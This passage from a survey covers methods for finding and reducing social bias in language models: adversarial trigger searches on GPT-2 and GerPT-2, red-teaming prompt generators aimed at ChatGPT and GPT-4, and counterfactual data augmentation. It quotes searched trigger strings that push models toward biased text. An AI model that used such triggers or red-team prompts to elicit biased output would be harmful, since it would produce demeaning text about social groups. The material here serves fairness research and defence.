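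The trigger raised average regard above 0.5 for both Black and White names and nearly closed the gap between the two averages. A second trigger, for gender, raised the average from 0.31 to 0.57 for female names and from 0.35 to 0.57 for male names. The table separates the names used in the search from those that were not.

| Groups compared | Names | Average regard without trigger | Average regard with trigger |
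|---|---|---|---|
| Black / White | Used in the search | 0.28 / 0.33 | 0.53 / 0.53 |
| Black / White | Not used | 0.31 / 0.39 | 0.53 / 0.51 |
| Female / male | Used in the search | 0.34 / 0.36 | 0.54 / 0.57 |
| Female / male | Not used | 0.29 / 0.35 | 0.59 / 0.57 |

The effect clearly extends to new names. Using varied names in the search helped, since triggers found with only one group's names worked less well for the other groups. The exact tie between the sexes is partly luck, because it averages a gap of 0.03 in favour of men and one of 0.02 in favour of women.

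The amount of bias there was to remove is less certain than the published statistics suggest. The z-score for the racial gap is about 2.3, not the published 22.7, and the gender result appears to contain the same error. The gender gap of 0.04 divided by the standard deviation of 0.03 gives a z-score of about 1.3, not the published 12.2. At 1.3, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

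The evidence that regard rose is stronger. The increase was 0.23 for Black names and 0.15 for White names, far more than random variation between names would produce. The safest interpretation is that the trigger made DialoGPT describe both groups more favorably, and probably also closed a modest racial gap.

### Three German triggers

Kraft repeated the search in German in 2021, running it three times. The model was GerPT-2, a German version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Five annotators labelled 378 sentences generated by the model, and the search used the 146 on which all five agreed. Kraft made a male and a female version of each sentence by hand because German nouns for occupations change with gender.

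Without a trigger, GerPT-2 wrote more favourably about women than about men, and the difference came from the contexts about respect. Kraft, Zorn and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Gender Bias in German Language Generation*, found the same bias in 2,000 GerPT-2 sentences, so the original result was probably not due to chance.

Shuffling the examples between runs produced three quite different triggers. All three reduced negative text and increased positive text, but only the first left no significant difference between the sexes. The second narrowed the gap in contexts about respect but created a new one in contexts about work, to the disadvantage of men (p = 0.02). With the third, women still received significantly more positive text about respect.

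The new gap may be a chance result. Across six comparisons (three triggers in two types of context), the probability of at least one result at p = 0.02 or below would be about 11 per cent if no real gaps existed. Even so, the search fully succeeded in only one of three runs, so it is much less dependable than it would appear from a single published trigger. Kraft proposes weighting the objective by the actual imbalance between the groups, which would add the comparison missing from the original formula.

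The German study also looked at what the sentences were about. Kraft compiled lists of keywords and checked each match by hand. Without a trigger, 4.7 per cent of the sentences about men and 0.7 per cent of those about women portrayed a criminal or violent person. Sexualized descriptions made up 2.6 per cent of the sentences about women, and no man was sexualized. The triggers removed almost all of these portrayals, but the link between women and caring for others remained.

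Caring descriptions usually have neutral or positive regard, so the mitigation objective favours them. Without a trigger, they made up 10.9 per cent of positive sentences about women and 6.7 per cent of those about men. With the first trigger, the regard gap closed, but the flattering stereotype of women as caring became more lopsided. The shares changed to 11.7 and 2.8 per cent, which raised the ratio between the sexes from 1.6 to 4.2.

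Kraft then placed the first trigger before prompts to GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. OpenAI offered that model only through an online interface, so nobody outside the company could compute the gradients needed to search for a new trigger. The trigger roughly halved negative text in contexts about respect and increased positive text, but it also shifted many descriptions towards jobs in sales. The test could not show whether the trigger would narrow a gender gap in GPT-3, because the model showed no significant gap without the trigger. With about 200 sentences per gender, the test could easily have missed a difference of several points.

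### A wider test on GPT2-XL

In 2023, Esiobu and colleagues ran a larger comparison of three methods on GPT2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. The first was a trigger search that started from random tokens and used the model's own texts as examples, which a classifier labeled good or bad. The second put a readable instruction before the prompt. People wrote the initial instructions, and a language model revised them over ten rounds, with the five best kept each time. The third, self-debiasing, works during decoding by lowering the probability of tokens that become more likely after a preface describing the coming text as offensive.

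The comparison covered the original regard prompts, which include six groups, and the extended set, which includes more than 700 identity terms. BiasScore is the percentage of groups for which the test cannot rule out a higher rate of negative text than the overall rate.

| Method | Negative regard, original prompts | BiasScore, original prompts | Negative regard, extended prompts | BiasScore, extended prompts |
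|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 66.7 | 18.5% | 66.8 |
| Instruction | 20.3% | 83.3 | 18.4% | 69.0 |
| Self-debiasing | 18.5% | 66.7 | 13.9% | 64.0 |
| Trigger | 18.2% | 50.0 | 20.1% | 61.1 |

On the original prompts, the trigger did best by both measures. Human raters found that negative regard fell from 22 to 15 per cent, almost the same drop as the classifier found. On the extended prompts, however, the trigger made the text more negative overall. A trigger that works for six groups and a handful of sentence openings may have no effect, or a harmful one, on hundreds of others.

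BiasScore nevertheless fell on both sets. On the original prompts it fell from 66.7 to 50.0, but with six groups this means that only one fewer group counted against the model. On the extended prompts, BiasScore improved even though negative text increased, because the score compares each group with an overall rate that had also risen. A developer could not have detected this increase from BiasScore alone.

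The highest negative share for any group also fell by less than the overall rate. Among the original six groups, gay people had the highest negative share before the trigger, between 31.4 and 38.1 per cent. With the trigger, straight people had the highest, at 25.8 to 32.2 per cent. At the midpoint of each range, the worst-treated group was about 10 points above the overall rate before the trigger and about 11 points above it afterwards. On a separate set of prompts for testing toxicity, the trigger raised the share of toxic text from 11.9 to 17.2 per cent. Esiobu and colleagues conclude that triggers do not always make GPT2-XL fairer.

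Esiobu and colleagues did not run the trigger search on BlenderBot 3, a conversational model with 175 billion parameters, because of the computing it would need. The readable instruction worked far better on this model than on the much smaller GPT2-XL, cutting negative regard from 34.6 to 20.0 per cent on the original prompts and from 29.7 to 19.5 per cent on the extended ones. They attribute the difference to the larger model's greater ability to follow instructions, which would make searching for gibberish triggers less necessary as models improve.

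### Readable prefixes

People can also choose the added words by hand. In *Nationality Bias in Text Generation*, Venkit, Gautam and colleagues (2023) had GPT-2 write 100 stories for each of 193 nationalities, from openings such as "The French people are". They then added "hopeful" and "hardworking", which an earlier study had found effective against anti-Muslim bias. They call this adversarial triggering, although they did not run a search for the words.

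Venkit and colleagues measured sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1 and grouped countries by number of internet users. In the group with the fewest users, average sentiment rose from 0.176 to 0.400. In the group with the most, it fell from 0.495 to 0.351. The gap therefore narrowed partly because text about the best-treated countries became less positive. They suggest that the added words offset a favourable bias that the model had learned from plentiful text about those countries. Adding an adjective also changes which people the sentence describes. "Hardworking French people" are a subset of French people, so a kind description of them does not show that the model has become fairer to the rest.

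More recent tests use whole instructions. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) bases its instructions on five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. One technique is to recognize a stereotype, imagine a person who defies it, and add concrete details about that person. On Sheng and colleagues' regard prompts, an instruction of this type reduced the negative share of text by Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from 10.70 to 5.55 per cent and raised the positive share from 45.52 to 73.53 per cent.

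The size of the fall in negative text is uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from 0.45 to 10.55 points. These figures also measure the level of regard, so they don't show whether the groups moved closer together. The large rise in positive text raises a different concern, because an instruction to imagine an admirable person will produce admirable people even where a neutral description would fit better.

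Instructions do not work equally well for every task. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two additions to a prompt that asked language models to assess job candidates. One asked the model to explain its reasoning, and the other encouraged diversity, equity and inclusion. Neither reliably reduced gender bias compared with the plain prompt. Both worked best on proposed pay, where the models favoured men, but neither removed the difference. The result does not contradict the gains in regard, because hiring judgements are not open-ended descriptions. However, a prefix that makes a model write more kindly about people may leave its decisions about them unequal.

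## Turning triggers into training examples

Researchers could also use bias triggers to choose which topics new text for further training should cover. For each trigger, Sheng and colleagues counted the most frequent words in GPT-2's text about Black people and about White people.

### Topics in the triggered text

A search for a string that would make GPT-2's text more negative about Black people and more positive about White people found "Ministers UNESCO lang stressed MemorTIT". With this string before the prompt, GPT-2 tended to write about international relations, whichever group the prompt mentioned. The frequent words for Black people included "terrorist" and "criminal", and those for White people included "diplomat" and "strong". A search in the opposite direction found "Konami Overwatch Blade Asylum Tropical GAME". This string moved the text towards games, and the frequent words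 were slightly more negative for White people.

The triggers largely determine the topics. A string that contains "Ministers" and "UNESCO" would lead almost any model, biased or not, to write about diplomacy, so only the difference between the groups within that topic is evidence of bias. The search selected the string because it produced such a difference. The result shows that GPT-2 can associate Black people with terrorism when the subject is international relations, but not that it would do so on plain prompts.

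Sheng and colleagues did not test their suggestion of adding training data on such topics.

### From topics to a retrained model

In practice, the suggestion implies six steps:

1. Search the model for bias triggers. The developer chooses which groups to compare and how many searches to run. One search is too few, since Kraft's three German runs gave three quite different strings. Topics that recur over many runs are safer to act on.
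2. Read off the topics. Words that are frequent for both groups name the topic, and words that are frequent for only one group show the unequal treatment. Because the shared words may simply echo the trigger, the developer should raise the topic in plain language, for instance with "At the summit, the Black person was described as", and keep it only if the gap remains.
3. Collect or write balanced text on those topics. The developer has to decide what mix of negative, neutral and positive descriptions every group should get. Equal shares can hide unequal content. If the negative texts portray one group as criminal and the other as clumsy, the numbers balance but the stereotype survives.
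4. Mix the new text into the training data. Too little will have no effect, and too much may damage the model's other abilities.
5. Measure regard again, on plain prompts and with a different measure from the one that selected the text. Fine-tuning on any text can shift regard, so the right comparison is a copy of the model trained on the same amount of ordinary text about the same topics.
6. Search for triggers again on the new model. The old strings may well stop working, because the search fitted them to the old model, so retesting them proves little. If a new search of the same length finds a string that produces an equally large gap, the training has only moved the weakness.

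A simple calculation shows why the amount of text matters. Let *p* be the share of negative descriptions in the existing training text about a group and topic, *b* the share in the new text, and *w* the new text's proportion of the total. If the model reproduced these frequencies exactly, its negative share would become

(1 − *w*) × *p* + *w* × *b*

Since *b* is the same for every group, the gap would shrink to (1 − *w*) times its old size. Suppose the existing shares are 40 per cent for one group and 20 per cent for another, and the new text is 20 per cent negative for both. If the new text makes up half the total, the shares become 30 and 20 per cent, so the gap halves. By this calculation, balanced text would close the gap completely only if it replaced all the old text. Text that leaned the other way would close it with less new text but could reverse it. Real models depart from this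 arithmetic, as the large shifts in OLMo 3 after fine-tuning show, so a developer would have to try several amounts of new text.

Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole procedure on a model that writes open-ended text.

### Differences from similar methods

A mitigation trigger also comes from a search, but it leaves the model unchanged. *Auto-Search and Refinement* (2025) does the same. It searches for bias-reducing triggers and then rewrites them as readable instructions, so that they work on models that outsiders can reach only through an online interface.

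Counterfactual data augmentation trains the model on text with group words swapped, usually throughout a corpus, whether or not the model is biased on the topic. The counter-trigger approach would focus on the topics where a search found a gap. This should need less text, but it doesn't address any bias the search missed.

Training on balanced content also differs from training on praise, because balanced content keeps some negative descriptions of every group. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned a model towards positive sentiment regardless of nationality, using sentences that paired every country with positive words, to study how fine-tuning affects the internal connections that contribute to bias. Such training could narrow a gap in sentiment, but the model might then describe people positively even where a neutral or critical description would be accurate.

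### Auto-Debias

The method most similar to the proposal is *Auto-Debias* (Guo, Yang and Abbasi, 2022), which searches for prompts on which a model's answers differ most between groups, then fine-tunes the model to give the same answers. It was applied to masked language models such as BERT, which fill in a blank in a sentence instead of continuing a text.

Each prompt consists of a group word such as "he" or "she", up to five searched words, and a blank. The search looks at the probability of stereotyped words, such as "manager" and "receptionist", in the blank. To compare *m* groups, it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their probability distributions *p*₁ to *p*ₘ:

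JSD = (1/*m*) × [KL(*p*₁ ‖ *p̄*) + … + KL(*p*ₘ ‖ *p̄*)]

Here *p̄* is the average of the distributions, and KL(*p* ‖ *q*) is the sum of *p*(*v*) × log[*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)] over the words *v*. The divergence is zero when all groups get identical predictions. For two groups it is at most log 2, about 0.69. If the only possible answers were "manager" and "receptionist", with probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent for "he" and 20 and 80 per cent for "she", the divergence would be 0.19.

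The search starts with the 5,000 most frequent words on Wikipedia and keeps the 100 that produce the largest divergence. It then extends each of these with every candidate word, keeps the best 100, and repeats this until the prompts are five words long. The 500 resulting prompts are ungrammatical, like GPT-2's triggers (one is "former united choice for new"), although they include words such as "professional" and "political".

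Fine-tuning then reduces the same divergence that the search increased. It needs no training text beyond the prompts, because the model's predictions for one group serve as the standard for the other. However, the divergence is zero whenever the predictions match, even if they are equally insulting, so this loss does not prevent the model from matching the groups by describing one less favourably. A developer who writes balanced training text instead can choose how favourable it should be.

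Guo and colleagues measured the results mainly with SEAT, a test of how closely a model's internal representations link group words to ideas such as career and family. A score of zero means no difference between groups. The average gender score fell from 0.35 to 0.14 in BERT, from 0.28 to 0.18 in ALBERT and from 0.67 to 0.20 in RoBERTa.

They also used CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher likelihood to the more stereotyped sentence, so 50 is ideal. On the gender pairs, RoBERTa's score fell from 55.0 to 49.8, but ALBERT's fell from 56.9 to 47.9, slightly past the ideal.

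The evidence on race is weaker. BERT's average SEAT score fell only from 0.23 to 0.18, and its score on one of the five subtests got worse. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison, reports that Auto-Debias raised BERT's CrowS-Pairs score for race from 58.1 to 65.1, further from the ideal. Success on one test of bias evidently does not guarantee success on another, even for the same model and groups.

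Guo and colleagues found that more prompts and longer training could bring SEAT scores very close to zero but weakened the model's command of language. The method also depends on lists of group words and stereotyped words, which are hard to compile and were missing for groups defined by education or income. *General Phrase Debiaser* (2023) extended the approach from single words to phrases such as "mathematical theory" and "dance art", again with masked models.

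### Equalising models that write text

Lan and colleagues adapted the idea to GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. Their method, HEIMAT, uses readable prompts instead of searched strings. The language model DeepSeek fills in six templates to produce short scenes, such as one about a young woman who is often in a hospital and has an unnamed job. HEIMAT uses the tested model's answers to build sets of prompts that differ only in the group mentioned, then trains that model to predict the same next token across each set. The loss is again the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

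The table gives CrowS-Pairs scores from Lan and colleagues, where 50 is ideal.

| Model | Training | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 58.0 | 58.1 |
| BERT | Counterfactual data augmentation | 56.1 | 56.7 |
| BERT | Auto-Debias | 54.9 | 65.1 |
| BERT | HEIMAT | 50.0 | 47.5 |
| GPT-2 | None | 56.9 | 59.7 |
| GPT-2 | Counterfactual data augmentation | 56.9 | 60.7 |
| GPT-2 | HEIMAT | 52.5 | 53.3 |
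| LLaMA-2 | None | 60.3 | 67.6 |
| LLaMA-2 | Counterfactual data augmentation | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| LLaMA-2 | HEIMAT | 54.1 | 55.6 |

HEIMAT came closer to 50 than counterfactual data augmentation in every comparison. This is encouraging for methods that first look for a model's biases, but HEIMAT also uses a different loss. It directly penalises differences between groups, while counterfactual data augmentation trains on ordinary text and relies on the balance of examples. The proposal to add balanced text on selected topics would be targeted like HEIMAT but would not use its loss, so these results do not show how well it would work.

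CrowS-Pairs measures which of two sentences a model rates as more likely, so a better score may not carry over to the text it writes. Lan and colleagues give one example of text LLaMA-2 generated from a prompt about a Black man. Before training, the model wrote that a white police officer had killed him. Afterwards, it wrote that he was in a coma after a serious accident. They see this as a weaker link between race and violence, but the continuation is still grim. Under the 2019 labelling guidelines, both texts would probably count as neutral in regard, because neither misfortune reflects on the man's character.

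Matching predictions token by token also makes less sense in longer text, where a fair answer about a woman will contain "she" and a fair answer about a man will contain "he". Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* and compare the quality of whole answers instead. They assembled about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. Where it should not, they trained the model to answer both prompts equally well.

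For each prompt, the model writes several answers and a reward model, trained on human preferences, scores them. If μ and μ′ are the average scores for the two prompts, the basic version of the method reduces

½(μ − μ′)²

The reward model was also biased, giving the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. Demir and colleagues therefore developed a version that swaps the group words in one set of answers and scores both sets under the same prompt. They found that standard reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the differences between groups. Their methods reduced the differences and preserved overall quality.

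This is the training half of the loop, applied to open-ended answers. The prompts come from four public collections, not from a search for the model's weak points. The score measures answer quality, not regard. The basic update raises the average score for the worse-served group but also lowers it for the better-served group, so only the ordinary reward for good answers works against levelling down.

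### Provoked failures and corrected answers

Su, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Red Teaming*, automated the search for triggers, using sentences that people can read. They trained a version of GPT-2 to write test sentences for a chatbot. Each sentence had a copy with the gender words swapped, and the reward was the difference in sentiment between the chatbot's two replies. This training raised the average gap from 0.19 to 0.46 for ChatGPT and from 0.19 to 0.47 for GPT-4. The largest possible gap is 2.

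Su and colleagues looked at the words in the 200 most effective sentences for each chatbot. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, they included "promiscuous", "cheated" and "violent". For Alpaca, a smaller model, they included "business" and "successful". These topic lists are easier to use than those from GPT-2's triggers because the sentences resemble things a user might type. Since the words differ between models, each model probably needs its own search.

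To make a corrected example, Su and colleagues took the reply with the more positive sentiment, swapped its gender words to create a second version, and attached each version to the matching sentence. Placing five such examples before the prompt cut GPT-4's gap from 0.47 to 0.27 and Alpaca's from 0.34 to 0.11. A plain instruction to respond without bias reduced the gaps to 0.38 and 0.21. Su and colleagues mention that the examples could also serve for fine-tuning, but they used them only in prompts.

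The more positive reply isn't always the better one. Alpaca disagreed when asked whether it was great that "the lady always gets paid less than the guys", but agreed when the sexes were swapped. A sentiment score would probably favour the agreeing reply, and copying it to both versions would train the model to approve of unequal pay for either sex. Anyone training on such pairs would need a better way to choose the reply.

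In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on corrected failures and repeated the process. Their method, which is unrelated to the earlier decoding method called self-debiasing, applies to models that write out their reasoning before answering. To provoke a failure, they forced the reasoning to begin with a stereotype, for example that a chief executive must be dominant and the male candidate is therefore more suitable. Models without this training sometimes wrote "wait" or "but" after such a start, but usually still reached a biased conclusion.

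Feng and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 questions from BBQ, a test in which stereotypes suggest wrong answers, paired with explanations written by GPT-4o. In two further rounds, the model produced its own biased answers and revised them several times. A revision became training data only if the last few versions agreed. The first stage raised the average score over six fairness tests and two reasoning tests from 77.5 to 80.8, and the two further rounds raised it only to 81.7.

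The model also improved without a forced biased start. On 1,000 BBQ questions, its errors fell from 89 to 26, and errors with stereotyped reasoning fell from about 26 to 6. This was a fairly easy test because the model had trained on questions from the same source. The filter relies on agreement between revisions, which is a reasonable sign of quality for BBQ questions because they have correct answers. It would need major changes to work for open-ended descriptions. A prompt such as "The woman was known for" has no correct continuation, and whether a model completes it fairly depends on the whole range of its answers.

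### Searching again after training

Evidence on the last step of the loop comes from image generators. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2025) tested models that other researchers had already treated to reduce bias. A language model wrote descriptions of people without stating their gender, while classifiers steered it towards wording that produced images of mostly men or mostly women.

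On a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for fairness, prompts written by people produced men 49 per cent of the time, while prompts found by the search did so 76 per cent of the time. A model can therefore appear fair on one set of prompts and still be heavily biased on others. The classifiers, the computationally demanding part of the search, added little, because a language model asked to write biased prompts without them reached 73 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. The search failed when it looked for prompts that favoured women, as its prompts produced women only 42 per cent of the time.

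Plitsis and colleagues also tried a gradient search, which found strings such as "nurse kerala matplotlib tbody". At least 93 per cent of these strings indicated a gender when they were supposed to be neutral, so they revealed little about hidden bias. The readable prompts were more informative, showing that words such as "computer" and "saxophone" were associated with men, and "library" and "garden" with women. A list of occupations would miss these associations. Plitsis and colleagues suggest adding the biases they found to the training data of debiasing methods, much as Sheng and colleagues did for text.

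## Ways to make balanced training text

After a search finds the topics on which a model treats groups unequally, the developer needs training text that treats those groups equally. A program can make this text from existing sentences by swapping the group they mention or the description they give. A language model can also rewrite the sentences, or people can write new ones.

These methods produce different mixes of text. Suppose a developer has 200 sentences on one topic. Of the 100 about group A, 60 are negative, and of the 100 about group B, 30 are negative.

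### Swapping the group

Counterfactual data augmentation usually makes its swapped copies with a dictionary of paired words. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022) used pairs such as "father" and "mother" or "housewife" and "househusband" to produce swapped copies of about 78 per cent of their training sequences.

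The two-sided version keeps both the original and the copy. In the example, each group then has its own 100 sentences plus copies of the other group's 100, and 90 of the 200 are negative. The gap disappears, but B's negative share rises from 30 to 45 per cent.

Researchers use "one-sided" for two different procedures. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026), it means training only on the swapped copies. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025), it means replacing some sentences about the group that the text mentions more often with versions rewritten to be about the other group.

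Counterfactual data substitution swaps the group in about half of the texts and leaves the rest unchanged, so the amount of text stays the same. Hall Maudslay and colleagues proposed it in 2019 because duplication gives a corpus unnatural statistics. Ordinary text keeps introducing new words as it gets longer, but a duplicated corpus is twice as long with hardly any new words. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (Tokpo and Calders, 2023) points out that this concern had no empirical proof.

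The table applies each procedure to the example.

| Procedure | Negative text about A | Negative text about B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Two-sided swapping | 90 of 200 (45%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Substitution in half of the texts | about 45 of 100 (45%) | about 45 of 100 (45%) |
| Swapped copies only | 30 of 100 (30%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Half of A's sentences rewritten about B | 30 of 50 (60%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |
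| Half of B's sentences rewritten about A | 75 of 150 (50%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |

Substitution balances the groups only on average. If the program chooses sentences at random, a set this small will typically have a gap of about seven points in either direction, though the gap becomes negligible in a large corpus. Training on swapped copies alone reverses the original gap. This can make sense for a model that has already learned the original pattern, because equal amounts of old and new text average 45 per cent for each group.

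Rewriting in one direction narrows the gap from 30 points to 20, but changes how only one group is portrayed. Turning sentences about A into sentences about B makes B look worse, while turning sentences about B into sentences about A makes A look better.

Görge and colleagues choose the direction by counting mentions. For *M* groups, their measure of imbalance is

DR = ½ × [|share of mentions for group 1 − 1/*M*| + … + |share of mentions for group *M* − 1/*M*|]

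The bias score is zero when the text mentions all groups equally often. A sample of web pages, news and Wikipedia contained 592,243 male words and 235,461 female ones, which gives a score of 0.216. Converting half of the male words to female ones would make 64 per cent of the words female, so an improved version of the method estimates how many sentences to change.

In the 60/30 example, however, the score is already zero because each group has 100 sentences about it. A program guided by this score would change nothing, despite the 30-point gap in negative text. Counter-trigger data augmentation needs equal descriptions of the groups, which is a different goal from equal counts.

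### Where swapping fails

Gupta and colleagues checked 500 swapped texts by hand and found 22 (4.4 per cent) faulty. Most of the errors were mismatches between names and pronouns, because their gender dictionary did not cover names. For example, one text kept the name of the baseball player Onelki Garcia but changed his pronoun, giving "she only allowed 1 hit".

Tokpo and Calders (2023) describe two sources of error in using a dictionary to swap gendered words. Some words have several meanings, so a program turned "her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" into "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". Other words, such as "herself", were missing from the dictionary, so a sentence about Laura "teaching herself some Python" became one about Anthony "teaching herself some Python".

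In a stricter check by Görge and colleagues, one person judged grammar, facts and context in 100 sentences for each attribute. Leaving a sentence unchanged counted as correct if swapping would have damaged it. Plain swapping was correct in 40 per cent of cases for gender, 23 per cent for age and 6 per cent for religion. These figures are not comparable with Gupta and colleagues' 4.4 per cent error rate, because that rate covers only sentences their program had swapped, and only gender.

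The improved version skips sentences with political or historical content, which it detects from keywords and years. A language model picks the replacement word in 80 per cent of cases, and the program picks at random in the rest to preserve variety. A language model then checks the result for grammar and factual errors. With these steps, correct decisions rose to 77 per cent for gender, 78 per cent for age and 46 per cent for religion.

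The extra care left much less text for some attributes. The program changed about 80,000 sentences for gender but about 1,300 for age and 1,200 for religion, so the imbalance in mentions fell by only 6 per cent for age and 7 per cent for religion. Görge and colleagues explain that gendered pronouns are often incidental to a sentence, whereas writers seldom mention age or religion unless it matters to the subject. A developer who wants balanced text about religion will therefore find few sentences suitable for swapping.

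Names can also signal gender, but some early methods skipped sentences that contained them or replaced them with a placeholder. Neither approach balances the names that appear in real text. Hall Maudslay and colleagues instead used American records to pair male and female first names that were similarly common and similarly specific to one gender.

Race is harder still, because words that signal it have no one-to-one partners. Gupta and colleagues compiled lists of nationalities, first names and surnames for four American groups, and replaced each word with a random one from another group's list. For example, "Vazquez and Maritza" became "Banks and Maritza". The program swapped first names and surnames independently, which could produce unlikely combinations. The list of Asian-American first names includes "May", "Long" and "Young", so under these rules the month "May" could be replaced with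 a first name from another group.

### Swapping the description

A program can also keep the group and change what the sentence says about it. In *More than Minorities and Majorities*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2024) call this "counter-attribute augmentation" and use "counter-target augmentation" for swapping the group. They designed both for more than two groups at once.

Counter-target augmentation creates a version of every sentence for each group, so the data grow with the number of groups. With four groups, a set of 1,120 training examples about race would become 4,480. Counter-attribute augmentation only doubles the data, however many groups there are. It also doesn't require matching each name with one from another group, which makes it attractive for race.

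In the 60/30 example, each negative sentence gains a non-negative copy and each non-negative sentence gains a negative one, so both groups end up with 100 negative sentences in 200. The negative share becomes 50 per cent whatever it was originally, so this method can make the training text more negative about every group. Adding only the non-negative copies avoids that but leaves the groups unequal, with A at 60 negative sentences in 160 (37.5 per cent) and B at 30 in 130 (23 per cent).

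Descriptions are also harder to pair than pronouns because some, such as "thief", have no obvious opposite. Zhao and colleagues use lists of negative and positive stereotypes, with "nurse", "cook" and "waitress" among the negative examples and "manager" and "lawyer" among the positive ones. Replacing "nurse" with "manager" changes what the sentence is about and treats one job as better than the other. The guidelines for labelling regard classify working as a waitress as neutral.

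Changing the group and the description together does not balance the text. A negative sentence about A would become a non-negative one about B, and a non-negative sentence about B would become a negative one about A. If the developer also kept the originals, A would have 130 negative sentences in 200 and B would have 70. The gap would still be 30 points, because each new sentence repeats the old association.

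### Rewriting with a model

A rewriting model can use the surrounding words to distinguish a master's degree from the master of a house. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) introduces PANDA, a dataset of 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten text for training such a model. It took 524 crowdworkers five months to produce. About 70 per cent of the rewrites change gender, and the rest are split almost evenly between race and age.

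Qian and colleagues used the pairs to fine-tune BART, a model that turns one text into another. The resulting rewriter takes a passage, a word in it that signals a group, and the new group. It changes that word and the other words that refer to the same person. The rewriter's output needed 5.2 word changes on average to match a human rewrite, compared with 7.9 and 9.3 for two rule-based tools. One of those tools turned "kiss her friends cheek" into "kiss him friends cheek", where the rewriter correctly wrote "his".

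The training pairs leave words such as "surgeon" and "pink" unchanged because the method aims to break their statistical links with gender. Changing "he" to "she" and "surgeon" to "nurse" would preserve the stereotype. Names are also uncertain signals of gender or race, but Qian and colleagues change them because earlier work had found it useful.

Rewritten passages replace the originals, so the amount of text stays the same. If each passage described one person and there were only two groups, replacement would reverse the gap in the example, as training on swapped copies alone does. But for pretraining, Qian and colleagues used passages of 256 tokens and changed one randomly chosen mention in each. Other people in the passage kept their group, so the result should lie between the original pattern and its reverse.

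The procedure weakens every association with a group, whether harmful or not. Qian and colleagues call for more targeted methods, and a trigger search could identify what to target.

FairFlow, the 2024 method by Tokpo and Calders, avoids the cost of human rewrites. It needs only one pair of words from the user, such as "she" and "he", and then has four steps:

1. A classifier learns to distinguish the two words by their embeddings and uses this to find other gendered words in a large body of text.
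2. A second model converts each word's embedding into a form that confines gender to a few of the numbers. It replaces those numbers with the other gender's average and converts the result back, which gives the word's partner.
3. A program swaps the paired words throughout the text. One language model marks words that look out of place in the new sentences, and another fills in replacements.
4. The original and corrected sentences become training pairs for a rewriting model.

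The correction step matters because a model trained on faulty swaps reproduces the faults. Tokpo and Calders tested this on short biographies using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Lower values suggest more fluent writing. Perplexity was 41.0 for the original biographies, 43.5 after dictionary swapping, 47.6 for a rewriter trained on the uncorrected swaps and 39.9 for FairFlow's output. FairFlow's lower score than the human-written originals shows that its text is predictable, but not that every swap is correct.

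On online comments, FairFlow's rewrites were again more fluent than those from dictionary swapping, but they changed the gender less reliably, and a rewrite that still mentions the original group does not help balance the data. A classifier gave FairFlow's rewrites an average score of 71 per cent for having changed gender, compared with 79 per cent for dictionary swapping.

*CoBA* makes larger changes by rebuilding each text from altered factual statements, which are triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (I, love, In-N-Out). It edits the triples, swaps gendered words, and shuffles or deletes some of the less important triples. The resulting sentences are more varied than those produced by a word swap.

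Its main purpose, however, is to improve classifiers, such as those that label film reviews as positive or negative. Several classifiers vote on which words determine a text's label, and the method edits the triples containing those words to reverse the label. If applied directly to descriptions of people, it could reverse both the judgement and the gender, which would leave the gap between genders unchanged. A developer would have to turn off the label reversal to use the method for balancing.

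Context-CDA, a method from Parihar and colleagues, swaps the gender words in news commentary and then uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct to rephrase each sentence with more context. Plain swaps can be too artificial, and the rephrasing is meant to make the new text more like pretraining data.

A filter then removes sentences that may be too confusing for the smaller model that will train on them. For each sentence *x*, the method generates *n* rephrasings and groups those that imply one another. It then calculates semantic entropy, which measures how uncertain the meaning is:

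SE(*x*) ≈ −(1/*n*) × [log P(*m*₁ | *x*) + … + log P(*m*ₙ | *x*)]

Here P(*m*ⱼ | *x*) is the total probability of the group of rephrasings that contains rephrasing *j*. The entropy is zero if all the rephrasings mean the same thing, and about 0.69 if they divide evenly between two meanings. The method discards the sentences with the highest entropy, for example the top 30 per cent.

Such a filter can upset the balance that swapping created. A biased model may assign lower probability to sentences that contradict a stereotype, so the filter may remove the sentences the developer most wants to keep. Suppose two-sided swapping has given each group 90 negative sentences in 200, and the filter removes 60 sentences per group. If it removes 20 negative sentences about A but 40 about B, the negative share becomes 50 per cent for A and 36 per cent for B. The developer should therefore count again after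 filtering, and should also check the added context, because the model that writes it may bring back stereotypes that the swap had removed.

### Writing new text

New text can cover topics that have too few sentences to swap. Gupta and colleagues cite Dinan and colleagues (2020) and Solaiman and Dennison (2021) as examples of training on a balanced dataset. Solaiman and Dennison use "values-targeted" data, which is text written to illustrate a chosen set of values.

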